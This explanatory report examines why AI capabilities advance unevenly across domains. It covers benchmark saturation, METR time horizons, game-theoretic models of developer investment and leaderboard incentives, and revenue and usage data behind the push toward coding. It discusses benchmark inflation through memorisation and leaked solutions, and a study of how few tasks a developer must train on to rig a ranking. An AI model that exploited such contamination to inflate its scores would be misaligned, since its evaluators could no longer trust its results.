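# Why AI improves faster in some domains than in others: developer investment, commercial demand and attention to benchmarks

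## Unequal progress and its possible causes

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. The general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT became good at programming and mathematics within a few years but remained weak at other tasks, some of which people find easy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this profile "jagged" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. By early 2026 the leading systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but they still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks.

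AI may have improved faster in programming and mathematics because developers worked harder on them, or because the same work yields more improvement in these fields. If effort explains most of the gap, a neglected field should catch up once a developer works on it, but if difficulty explains most of it, extra spending will bring little improvement until somebody finds a better method.

### Training and testing

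A domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar skills, such as software engineering, mathematics or computer use (operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard). A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models. Its effort in a domain is the staff, data, training tasks and computing power it devotes to that domain.

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, and can favour a domain through their choice of data. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from the data. Post-training then refines the model and lets developers target a domain more directly. They can train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and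 the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A score that a program can compute reliably, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests, is called a verifiable reward. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so a developer's choice of domains can matter more than it did when most gains came from larger pre-training runs.

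Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) states that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of publication. The research institute Epoch AI uses the paper's statistical method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for a model's general capability. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

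### Time horizons across domains

A second yardstick uses human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. Most of them worked at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs the AI on the same task several times. A curve fitted to the results gives the probability p that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

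log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The parameter α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time t at which log₂ t = α/β.

A two-hour time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do any two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

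On software and research tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and METR (2026) reproduced this figure with a larger set of tasks. In 2025 METR applied the method to other domains and, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains. The horizons themselves differed far more than their growth rates. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR (2026) later attributed partly to poor perception. Computer-use horizons were still growing at similar rates, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

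A gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to between five and seven doublings. If two domains double at the same pace, that ratio stays fixed and the weaker domain follows the stronger at a constant delay. An explanation of the gap in computer use therefore largely has to account for a late start or a low starting point, at least over the period METR studied. The size of the gap is also uncertain. On OSWorld, a common benchmark for computer use, people take a median of about 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI. Results on such short tasks are weak evidence of how a model would perform on an hour of office work.

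METR also warns that its choice of tasks may bias its results. Like most makers of benchmarks, it mainly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. A domain in which nobody expects progress soon is therefore unlikely to get a benchmark, and a survey of benchmarks will miss it. METR adds in the same note that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training task. Benchmarks with automatic grading thus tend to cover work that developers find easy to train on. Both effects would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is across all useful work.

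Newer measurements are broader, though none repeats the comparison with better data. The broadest, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The models answered in text, and people with relevant work experience judged whether a manager would accept the answers without edits. Across all models, they judged 60% of answers acceptable. The rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair. Computer and mathematical jobs were below average at 55.6%, although their tasks were also among the longest. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in nearly all job families.

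That result is evidence against the idea that AI is improving quickly at programming and not at all in other domains. However, the survey only included tasks that fit into a written prompt and an answer of at most 700 words, so it leaves out work that requires opening files or navigating software, where METR found its largest gap.

*Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time for this length ranged from 246 to 387 days across domains, but several domains had few benchmarks, and the paper treats the differences as only suggestive. Progress also varies within programming. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares progress on a large collection of benchmarks, finds stronger progress on well-specified tasks that automatic tests can check, and often slower progress on tasks that require tools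 or very long documents.

The shortest doubling time comes from robotics, one of the youngest fields. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine general-purpose models could control a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. The best scores doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. The doubling time for software is 196 days, but these numbers do not support the conclusion that robotics is the fastest-improving domain.

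### Why speeds are hard to compare

The robotics figure measures how fast a percentage score doubles, while the software figure measures how fast the length of tasks doubles, based on the time they take humans. The best robotics models scored between 45% and 48%, counting partial progress. Since no score can exceed 100%, a model at 48% can double its score only once, while a time horizon has no such limit. The significance of a one-point gain also depends on the starting score. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the score but may reflect a few lucky attempts, while a rise from 98% to 99% halves the remaining failures, which could make a system usable.

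Human time has a similar problem as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, which is good reason to take this finding seriously. Two domains at different points on the scale may therefore have the same doubling time but improve by quite different amounts.

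The steepness β creates a larger distortion. Mertens and colleagues fitted a version of METR's curve in which newer models raise the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes over failures) by a fixed amount δ per month. To keep the success rate constant while δ accumulates, tasks must grow longer, and the time they need to double in length works out as

doubling time = log₁₀ 2 × |β| / δ

where β is now the change in log-odds for a tenfold increase in task length. In the survey β was only −0.27, because success depended weakly on length, and the task length that models could handle doubled every 2.7 months. In the software data of Kwa and colleagues the same quantity is −1.08, four times as steep. An identical monthly gain in log-odds on those tasks would produce a doubling time of about 10.8 months. The models in the two cases would be improving equally fast by one measure and at a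 fourfold difference by the other.

In the same survey, task length doubled in under three months, but the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second figure as a measure of speed because, when the curve is almost flat, a tiny rise would produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no extra work done. In about half of the job families, they could not distinguish the curve's slope from zero, so a time horizon has no clear meaning there.

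Index points avoid some of these difficulties but have others. When the Epoch Capabilities Index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, but this was an observed match between two scales and may not hold for later models. The index also cannot show which domains improve fastest, because Epoch AI scales its single-domain versions to the level of the general one. More fundamentally, the distance between two scores depends on the shape of the curve that links capability to benchmark results, and the method assumes the same shape for every benchmark. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the intervals are therefore a product of this assumption, and that the data give much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how much better it is.

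Lewis has the same doubt about time horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the gain from that single update would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time humans need grows exponentially as tasks become harder, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential gains in minutes. The data also fit the opposite interpretation. His point about the choice of tests is harder to dismiss. Designers pick benchmarks that can distinguish current models from the next ones, and around 2024 many new benchmarks appeared in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released models trained to reason in steps. Part of the acceleration that both measures show from that year could come from this change in what people measured, though Lewis calls the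 evidence for this far from conclusive.

These objections do not remove the large differences. Choosing a different curve would not easily eliminate a factor of 40 to 100 in human time, and most of the objections do not affect the ranking of models on a single benchmark. Small differences in doubling time between domains are much less reliable, especially when the tasks differ in length or in how strongly length affects success.

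### An accounting of score growth

Suppose that one had settled on a unit. The growth of scores in a domain over some period could then come from four sources:

score growth = effort × improvement per unit of effort + spillover + gains that exist only on the test

A pupil preparing for a Spanish exam illustrates the terms. Effort is the number of hours she spends on Spanish. Improvement per hour depends on what she practises and how. She may learn vocabulary quickly because she can check it against a key, while her pronunciation hardly changes if nobody corrects it. Spillover is what she gains without studying Spanish. Her French lessons help with the grammar, and being a year older helps with every subject. The last term covers the marks she gains without getting better at Spanish, because she has seen last year's paper and the teacher reuses its questions.

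For an AI developer, effort might mean buying thousands of programming tasks and the computing power to train on them. A domain is intrinsically difficult if a unit of effort produces little improvement with the methods of the time. Computer use is a plausible example. A model working on software reads and writes text, whereas on a screen, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out, it works with pixels and clicks instead. A model with better vision could improve far more from the same training tasks, so difficulty in this sense can fall even if the domain itself does not change.

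Spillover includes transfer from work on other domains and the broad gains from larger models and longer pre-training. The robot experiments may be an example. Leet and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than systems built for robots, and newer releases usually scored much higher. Without knowing what the developers trained on, we cannot tell how much of that improvement was spillover and how much came from training on robot tasks or similar ones.

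Gains that exist only on the test are better documented in programming. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models repair reported faults in real software projects. Drawing on earlier research, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that models given only the description of a problem can name the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, which suggests that they memorised parts of it. Leaked solutions and weak tests may have inflated success rates severalfold. A domain with famous benchmarks is more exposed to such inflation, so it could explain part of programming's apparent lead, although practical use leaves no doubt that the models improved.

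The equation is an accounting identity, and changing one of its terms can change another. Yield, the improvement per unit of effort, usually falls once a developer has used up the easy gains. Because effort and yield multiply, there is also no single correct way to divide a gap between them. Suppose that in one domain 4 units of effort bring 3 points each, for a gain of 12, while in another 1 unit brings 1 point. Giving the second domain the effort of the first would add 3 points, and giving it the yield of the first would add 2. The remaining 6 points of the 11-point gap appear only if both change together, so they cannot be attributed to either one alone. It is more useful to ask what a specific change would do, such as tripling the effort in a lagging domain.

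If AI improved faster in domains that received more effort, that would be weak evidence that effort caused the difference, because developers choose where to work. A pupil who notices that her Spanish improves quickly and her physics does not may move most of her study hours to Spanish. By the end of the term her Spanish has improved more, but an extra hour of physics might still have done almost nothing. Similarly, a developer that expects reinforcement learning to work well in programming will put more effort there. An observer who looks only at effort and results will then credit effort with some of the progress that occurred because programming was easier to improve.

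Easy grading also makes the causes harder to separate, because it makes a domain easier to train on and progress in that domain easier to measure with benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* observes that progress is fastest where the field has built strong benchmarking infrastructure, and suggests that better standardised tests may be a condition for faster progress elsewhere. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if tests accumulated where progress was already easy.

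The correlation between effort and progress can also make effort look less effective than it is. A developer may spend heavily on a domain because it lags and customers want it, and large effort would then coincide with modest gains. Better evidence would come from a change in effort unrelated to how much progress the developer expected. Outsiders can seldom observe such changes because, as Bengio and colleagues note, there is little public information about how developers build their most advanced models.

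---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (S11) because the fetch tool had refused the metr.org copy as "not to be used". The researcher asked you to confirm its use, and I saw no confirmation. The section reports the study only through other pages, so it lacks the study's score-conversion steps, the 2-to-6-month doubling times and the Tesla figure. I can add them if you clear the page.

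## How competing developers divide effort among domains

A developer might neglect a domain because improvement there is difficult, because few customers would pay for it, or because a rival is already too far ahead.

Economists study this kind of choice as directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which technologies firms develop. The price effect favours technologies whose products sell at high prices, usually those that work with a scarce input. The market size effect favours technologies that many people can use, which are those that work with an abundant one. Acemoglu's MIT lectures, *Directed Technological Change* (2016), model a choice between technologies that help skilled workers and technologies that help unskilled ones. Firms develop more of whichever type earns more. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily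 one kind of worker can replace the other. If replacement is easy, a growing supply of skilled workers hardly lowers the price of what they make, so the market size effect is stronger.

An AI developer's return on a unit of effort is the number of points of improvement it brings multiplied by what each point earns. For example, a unit of effort might bring 1 point in programming and 2 in contract law, with each point earning $3 million in programming and $1 million in law. The developer then starts with programming, which earns $3 million per unit of effort against $2 million for law, although law is easier to improve. It turns to law only when a unit of effort in programming brings less than two thirds of a point, and so earns less than $2 million. Heavy investment in a domain therefore doesn't prove that the domain is easy to improve.

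The market size effect fits AI developers well. A developer can sell the same model to every customer, so a larger market makes it easier to recover the cost of training. The price effect fits less well, because developers mostly charge by the amount of text or by the month, whatever the subject. Acemoglu's framework also gives each technology its own line of research, whereas one AI model serves many domains and training in one can help in others. Finally, inventors in his framework hold a monopoly on what they invent, but an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival's model, so the value of an improvement depends on how good the rival already is.

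### A contest over several domains

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, build a model around this rivalry. N developers compete in K domains. Developer i chooses how much to invest in each, which gives a list of amounts x_i. A production function F_i turns these amounts into a list of capabilities, θ_i = F_i(x_i), and work in one domain may improve another as well. The developer's payoff, or utility, is

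u_i = [1/(N − 1)] Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(x_i1 + … + x_iK)

where j runs over the rivals and k over the domains. In words, the payoff is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the developer expects to win, minus the cost c of everything it invests. The weight w_k is the importance of domain k, and the weights add up to 1. The function σ turns a lead in capability into a probability of winning, which is 50% when two developers are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. A common choice is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The same curve underlies the Elo ratings of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which users choose between the answers of two models. Raman and colleagues use the win rate as a simple measure of competitive success and do not assume that developers literally train for one leaderboard.

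A developer gains from investing a little more in a domain as long as

w_k × σ′(lead) × improvement per unit of investment > cost per unit

Here σ′ is the slope of the curve, the rate at which the chance of winning rises with capability. For the logistic curve, it is 1/4 when the rivals are level and shrinks as either pulls ahead. Two developers with the same potential customers and equally good methods may therefore have different incentives to invest, because one is closer to its rivals in capability than the other is.

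The model's predictions are about Nash equilibria, sets of investments in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Raman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough compared with the curvature of σ. Otherwise there may be none. For example, two developers would have no equilibrium if capability grew in proportion to investment and a small lead almost guaranteed a win. If they were level, each would gain by investing slightly more. If one invested and the other gave up, the one that had given up would gain by investing enough to overtake its rival.

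### Similar rivals and specialists

If all developers have the same production function, the model has an equilibrium in which they invest identically and end up with identical capabilities. If their production functions differ slightly, their relative strengths remain similar. Raman and colleagues measure this with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two developers have the same relative strengths, even if one is better overall. When two production functions differ by at most a small amount ε, in both their outputs and their slopes, the similarity is below 1 by an amount of order ε². This holds only if the equilibrium is stable, so that a slight difference in production functions cannot cause a large change in investment.

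Developers with very different methods can become alike too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leaderboard gives the second of two domains a weight of 0.65. One developer improves in that domain mainly through the second type of investment and spends 0.545 units on it, while the other improves mainly through the first type and spends 0.518 units on that. Both still reach a capability of about 0.02 in the first domain and about 0.3 in the second, and the similarity of their profiles is 0.99999. If several real developers are all strong in programming, this could be as much because they are all rewarded for it as because they all find it easy to improve.

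Developers specialise only if each has a comparative advantage in a different domain, meaning that it is relatively better than its rival at turning investment into capability there. Raman and colleagues show that if the developers' marginal costs of capability differ by at least some minimum amount throughout the relevant range, their equilibrium capabilities must also differ by at least some minimum amount. Part of that difference can be in overall capability, so it does not always mean that the developers have different relative strengths.

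### A worked example

The paper's simplest case of specialisation has two developers, here called A and B, and two domains of equal weight, here called programming and writing. If A invests x in programming, its capability there is ln(1 + x). If it invests y in writing, its capability there is only ¼ ln(1 + y). B has the opposite strengths. A total investment of s costs s/18, so a unit of investment has to raise the overall win rate by about 5.6 percentage points to break even.

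Suppose A invests one unit in programming and B invests one unit in writing. A's programming capability is log 2, about 0.69, while B's is zero. A therefore wins a programming comparison with probability σ(log 2) = 2/3 and, by the same reasoning, a writing comparison with probability 1/3. Its overall win rate is 1/2 and its payoff is 1/2 − 1/18 = 4/9, or 44.4 percentage points. The table shows A's results for other investments if B's investment stays the same. All figures are percentages or percentage points, rounded after calculation.

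| A's investment | Wins in programming | Wins in writing | Overall win rate | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in programming | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 2 in programming | 75.0 | 33.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 43.1 |
| ½ in each | 60.0 | 35.6 | 47.8 | 5.6 | 42.3 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 1 in writing | 50.0 | 37.3 | 43.6 | 5.6 | 38.1 |

Neither developer can raise its payoff by changing its investments. A's payoff is concave in its own investment, so if no small change raises it, no large change does either. When one developer leads by log 2, the slope of σ is 2/9. The last bit of A's programming investment therefore earns ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18 per unit, which is exactly its cost. The first bit of writing investment would earn ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36 per unit, half its cost. The same calculation applies to B with the domains reversed.

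A's lack of progress in writing is weak evidence of how difficult writing is for A. In this example, A would invest nothing in writing at any productivity up to ½. An outsider would see no progress whether A's productivity there was 0.05 or 0.45, although writing would be nine times as easy to improve at 0.45. Moderate differences in yield can produce extreme differences in effort, so the resulting gap in capability exaggerates the gap in difficulty.

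If both developers had a productivity of 1 in both domains, each would invest 1.25 units in programming and 1.25 in writing. Each would still win half of its comparisons while investing two and a half times as much, and users would get models that are good at both programming and writing.

Whoever designs a leaderboard chooses the weights, including the weight on programming, w. If B invests nothing in programming, A's best investment in it is √(18w) − 2, or zero if w is below 2/9. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 increases A's investment from 1 to about 1.29 units and cuts B's investment in writing from 1 to about 0.68. When w is 0.8, A invests about 1.79 units in programming and B invests nothing at all.

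B stays out of programming even if the leaderboard counts only programming. A higher weight makes programming more valuable to B, but it also leads A to invest more, and the larger A's lead, the less a small improvement helps B. If A and B were equally productive, both would respond to a higher weight. A weight of 0.6 would move each to 1.7 units in programming and 0.8 in writing. A popular benchmark may therefore lead a whole industry to invest more in a domain, or only the developers already ahead in it, depending on how much the developers' methods differ.

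### Repeated contests and other leaderboard games

Raman and colleagues also model a contest with many periods, because a one-off contest cannot show whether a neglected domain catches up. Investment accumulates across periods, and each developer maximises its payoff for the current period. The paper gives conditions under which a lagging developer closes at least a fixed fraction of its gap in a domain every period. The main condition is that the developer can still improve in that domain by an amount related to the size of the gap. The fraction is larger if better capability brings many more wins and smaller if marginal costs rise steeply.

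This condition nearly assumes that the lagging domain is not intrinsically difficult. If further investment brought almost no improvement while the gap remained large, the guarantee would fail. The model explains how catch-up could happen but provides no evidence that it can happen in any particular domain. On LM Arena, developers improved more where they lagged, and some also had lasting strengths. Raman and colleagues warn, however, that their data cannot show that leaderboard competition caused either pattern.

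*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a developer values having the top model on particular leaderboards, rather than every win in a head-to-head comparison whatever the model's final rank. Such a leaderboard might cover only open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), or only models below a certain size or price. A developer can gain from submitting a model with no chance of winning overall, because it may come first in a smaller class. Under this assumption, developers could put effort into a cheap or fast model as readily as into a new domain.

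A developer may also be able to reach first place by working on only a few tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a collection of benchmark tasks as an election in which the tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and training a model on the tasks themselves is manipulation. The paper calculates the smallest share of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. A developer that cared only about rank would have no reason to go beyond that share, so its effort could be narrower than the list of tasks suggests.

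The way a leaderboard combines its results can also affect how much models specialise. According to Raman and colleagues, *Impacts of aggregation on model diversity and consumer utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that ranking models by ordinary win rate can make them more alike, while some weighted win rates encourage specialisation. Raman and colleagues also cite *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), which examines whether a leaderboard still ranks models by underlying quality once developers adapt their post-training to it.

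### A simulated market

In all of these models, developers respond to a reward that somebody else has fixed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which scores also affect who receives customers and money. The market contains six fictional developers, 51 groups of users, an organisation that publishes benchmarks, a regulator, a media outlet and four types of funder. Each run covers 40 simulated months. In some runs the developers follow fixed rules, and in others a language model plays each developer's strategy team.

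Every month a developer divides its budget among research, safety and product work. It then chooses what to research by giving 80% weight to what it believes the benchmarks reward and 20% to what its users seem to value. It cannot see exactly which skills a benchmark rewards, so it revises its beliefs whenever a score differs from what it expected. High scores attract users and funders, whose money increases the next budget, but user satisfaction depends on the skills that users need from the AI.

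In the simulation, the benchmarks weight domains differently from users' needs. Reasoning has an average weight of about 0.26 across the 13 benchmarks and coding about 0.18, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 in users' needs. Communication averages about 0.17 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.27 in users' needs at the start. Safety averages about 0.15 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.22 in users' needs by the end, when organisations make up more of the market. A developer that follows benchmark scores therefore invests more in reasoning and coding, and less in communication, than its users need.

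Dave and colleagues use the simulation to test what happens when benchmark makers keep their questions and scoring weights private. They measure the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it best matches. In the runs with language models, private benchmarks narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. On the clinical benchmark, for example, the gap widened because the private version gave slightly more credit for reasoning. The benchmark mainly measures medical knowledge, but the developers had invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. Scores therefore rose although the models had become no more useful to the people who needed medical knowledge.

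The result depends on which benchmarks exist when developers start investing. When Dave and colleagues included a benchmark of specialist expertise from the beginning, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. An early choice of benchmarks can have a lasting effect on the skills developers build, at least in a market that works like this one.

The simulation's results may not hold in real markets. Dave and colleagues set the benchmark weights by hand, judged users' needs from surveys and similar evidence, and gave benchmark signals a weight of 80% in every run. The mismatch between investment and needs is therefore an assumption of the simulation, and its size is not an estimate of the mismatch in the real industry. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal tests, and it may not apply to companies that test models on their own work before buying.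 Dave and colleagues describe it as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

This simulation and the contest model contain no records of what real developers spent on each domain, so they don't show how real developers divide their effort. A direct test would need those records from before and after a leaderboard changed its weights.

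## Commercial demand and the push toward coding

AI developers publish little about what they spend on each domain, but they do publish some revenue and usage figures, which show that coding became a large business in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to tell whether demand from programmers led developers to work on coding or arose because the models could already code.

### From code completion to coding agents

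The first commercial coding assistants completed a line or a function while the programmer typed. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-3, a general language model, could write simple programs without special training, and in 2021 it trained a version called Codex on public code. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, built its assistant Copilot on Codex, previewed it in June 2021 and put it on sale a year later.

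A coding agent does more of the job. It reads a project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The start-up Cognition announced an early one, Devin, in March 2024. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released an agent that spring, reusing the name Codex. By then programmers were already using Anthropic's models through other companies' software. *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent* (Pike, 2025) describes a year of almost daily work with Claude Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Pike considered versions 3.5 and 3.7 of the model "the least-bad coding models yet".

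Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when Claude Code first came out, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Wheatley (2026), *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

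Anthropic has reported Claude Code's revenue separately as a run-rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. On 12 February 2026 it put the product's run-rate at over $2.5 billion, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. It gave a run-rate of $14 billion for the whole company the same day, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of the total. Anthropic also said that Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it began the year at no more than about $1.25 billion. The company's total at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, according to a later statement that Willison also quotes. Claude Code's share therefore rose from at most about 14%, and the product accounted for at least a quarter of the company's growth over those six weeks.

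These percentages probably understate how much Anthropic earned from coding. Anthropic also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which other companies pay to use each time their software sends a request to a model. When a programmer uses Claude in Cursor, Anthropic's income comes through the API and is not counted as Claude Code revenue. Some people also use Claude Code for work other than programming, which inflates the coding figure, but by a smaller amount.

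Much of the money came from businesses. Enterprise customers accounted for over half of Claude Code's run-rate revenue in February, according to Converge Digest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, Meta and Microsoft were among the firms that spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, but they have more recently pushed their staff towards in-house tools. Both also train AI models, so large bills from a competitor gave them another reason to work on AI coding themselves.

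OpenAI's commercial return on Codex is less clear because the company does not report Codex revenue separately from its other products, according to Amplifying (2026), which tracks the market for developer tools. Amplifying counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026. Hindustan Times reported that daily use rose tenfold between early August and October.

Part of the demand in early 2026 came from a trend of employers urging staff to use as much AI as possible. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks and objected in particular to heavy use by non-engineers, such as to convert documents into slides. Other companies limited engineers' use too. If employers cut other uses before programming, coding's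 share of paid use rises even if nobody values coding more than before.

### How use divides among domains

Revenue figures seldom distinguish between domains, so the best evidence of what customers do with AI comes from studies of their messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts by topic. The sample contained more than 1.5 million messages that 130,000 people sent between May 2024 and July 2025 (Entrepreneur, *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*). Practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, writing 24% and searches for information another 24%. Programming made up only 4.2% (UNU, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). Among messages about work, 40% concerned writing.

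Anthropic's users are different. Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from its API and its chat website, Claude.ai, for the March 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its models. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. That category is somewhat broader than programming and the period is later, but definitions alone can hardly explain such a wide gap. People who wanted help with code seem to have chosen Claude more often than people who wanted advice or a letter.

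Computer and mathematical tasks were also moving from the chat website to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, their share rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Anthropic attributes part of the change to Claude Code, which by then made up a large share of the API traffic it sampled. However, Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and the study labels each one as a separate task, so one programming job can count many times. A Super Bowl advertisement also brought casual users to the website, where personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

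The highest figure for coding comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers about 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. A chart from OpenRouter shows that programming grew from 11% of all tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November. Relative to all other uses combined, programming grew about eightfold.

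| Source | Period | What it counts | Share for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | May 2024 to July 2025 | Messages | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations | 35% (all computer and mathematical tasks) |
| OpenRouter | May 2025 | Tokens | 11% |
| OpenRouter | November 2025 | Tokens | About 50% |

Some of the difference between the first row and the last comes from the unit of measurement. A coding agent may read dozens of files before it changes one line, while a request for a recipe takes a few sentences. If 4.2% of messages concerned programming and each used 20 times as many tokens as a message on any other topic, programming would account for about 47% of tokens.

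An AI developer's income depends more on tokens than on messages. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount they use, so a programmer whose agent works all day brings in far more revenue than somebody who asks for advice twice a week. This holds only if the programmer pays by use. Anthropic stopped subscribers from running third-party agents on flat-rate plans because the computing cost was unsustainable, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Following paid tokens would lead a developer to work on coding rather than on writing and advice, which account for more messages.

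None of these studies measures what people would pay for in a domain where AI does not yet work well. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, in its first look at business use of the API, observed that companies tend to adopt a new technology for a narrow set of tasks before they extend it to others. Coding may dominate because businesses adopted AI there first, and its share could fall as they find other uses. Programmers made up about 80% of Codex users in June 2026, but the number of other users was growing more than three times as fast, according to Amplifying. Some of these newcomers now write code too. OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex.

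### The developer as its own customer

AI developers employ many programmers and need a lot of software to train and test their models. A better coding model therefore lowers their own costs, while a model that is better at contract law barely affects them.

In early 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, a rate that would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the company's data and found that usage had recently been doubling roughly every month. From about June the agents' total running time exceeded the staff's working time, and by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days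 for every day of human labour. These figures count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

Anthropic reports a similar change. From April 2026, its internal use of Claude, again valued at customer prices, was worth more each month than the company spent on staff, excluding stock awards, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The blogger Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, that this loop is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

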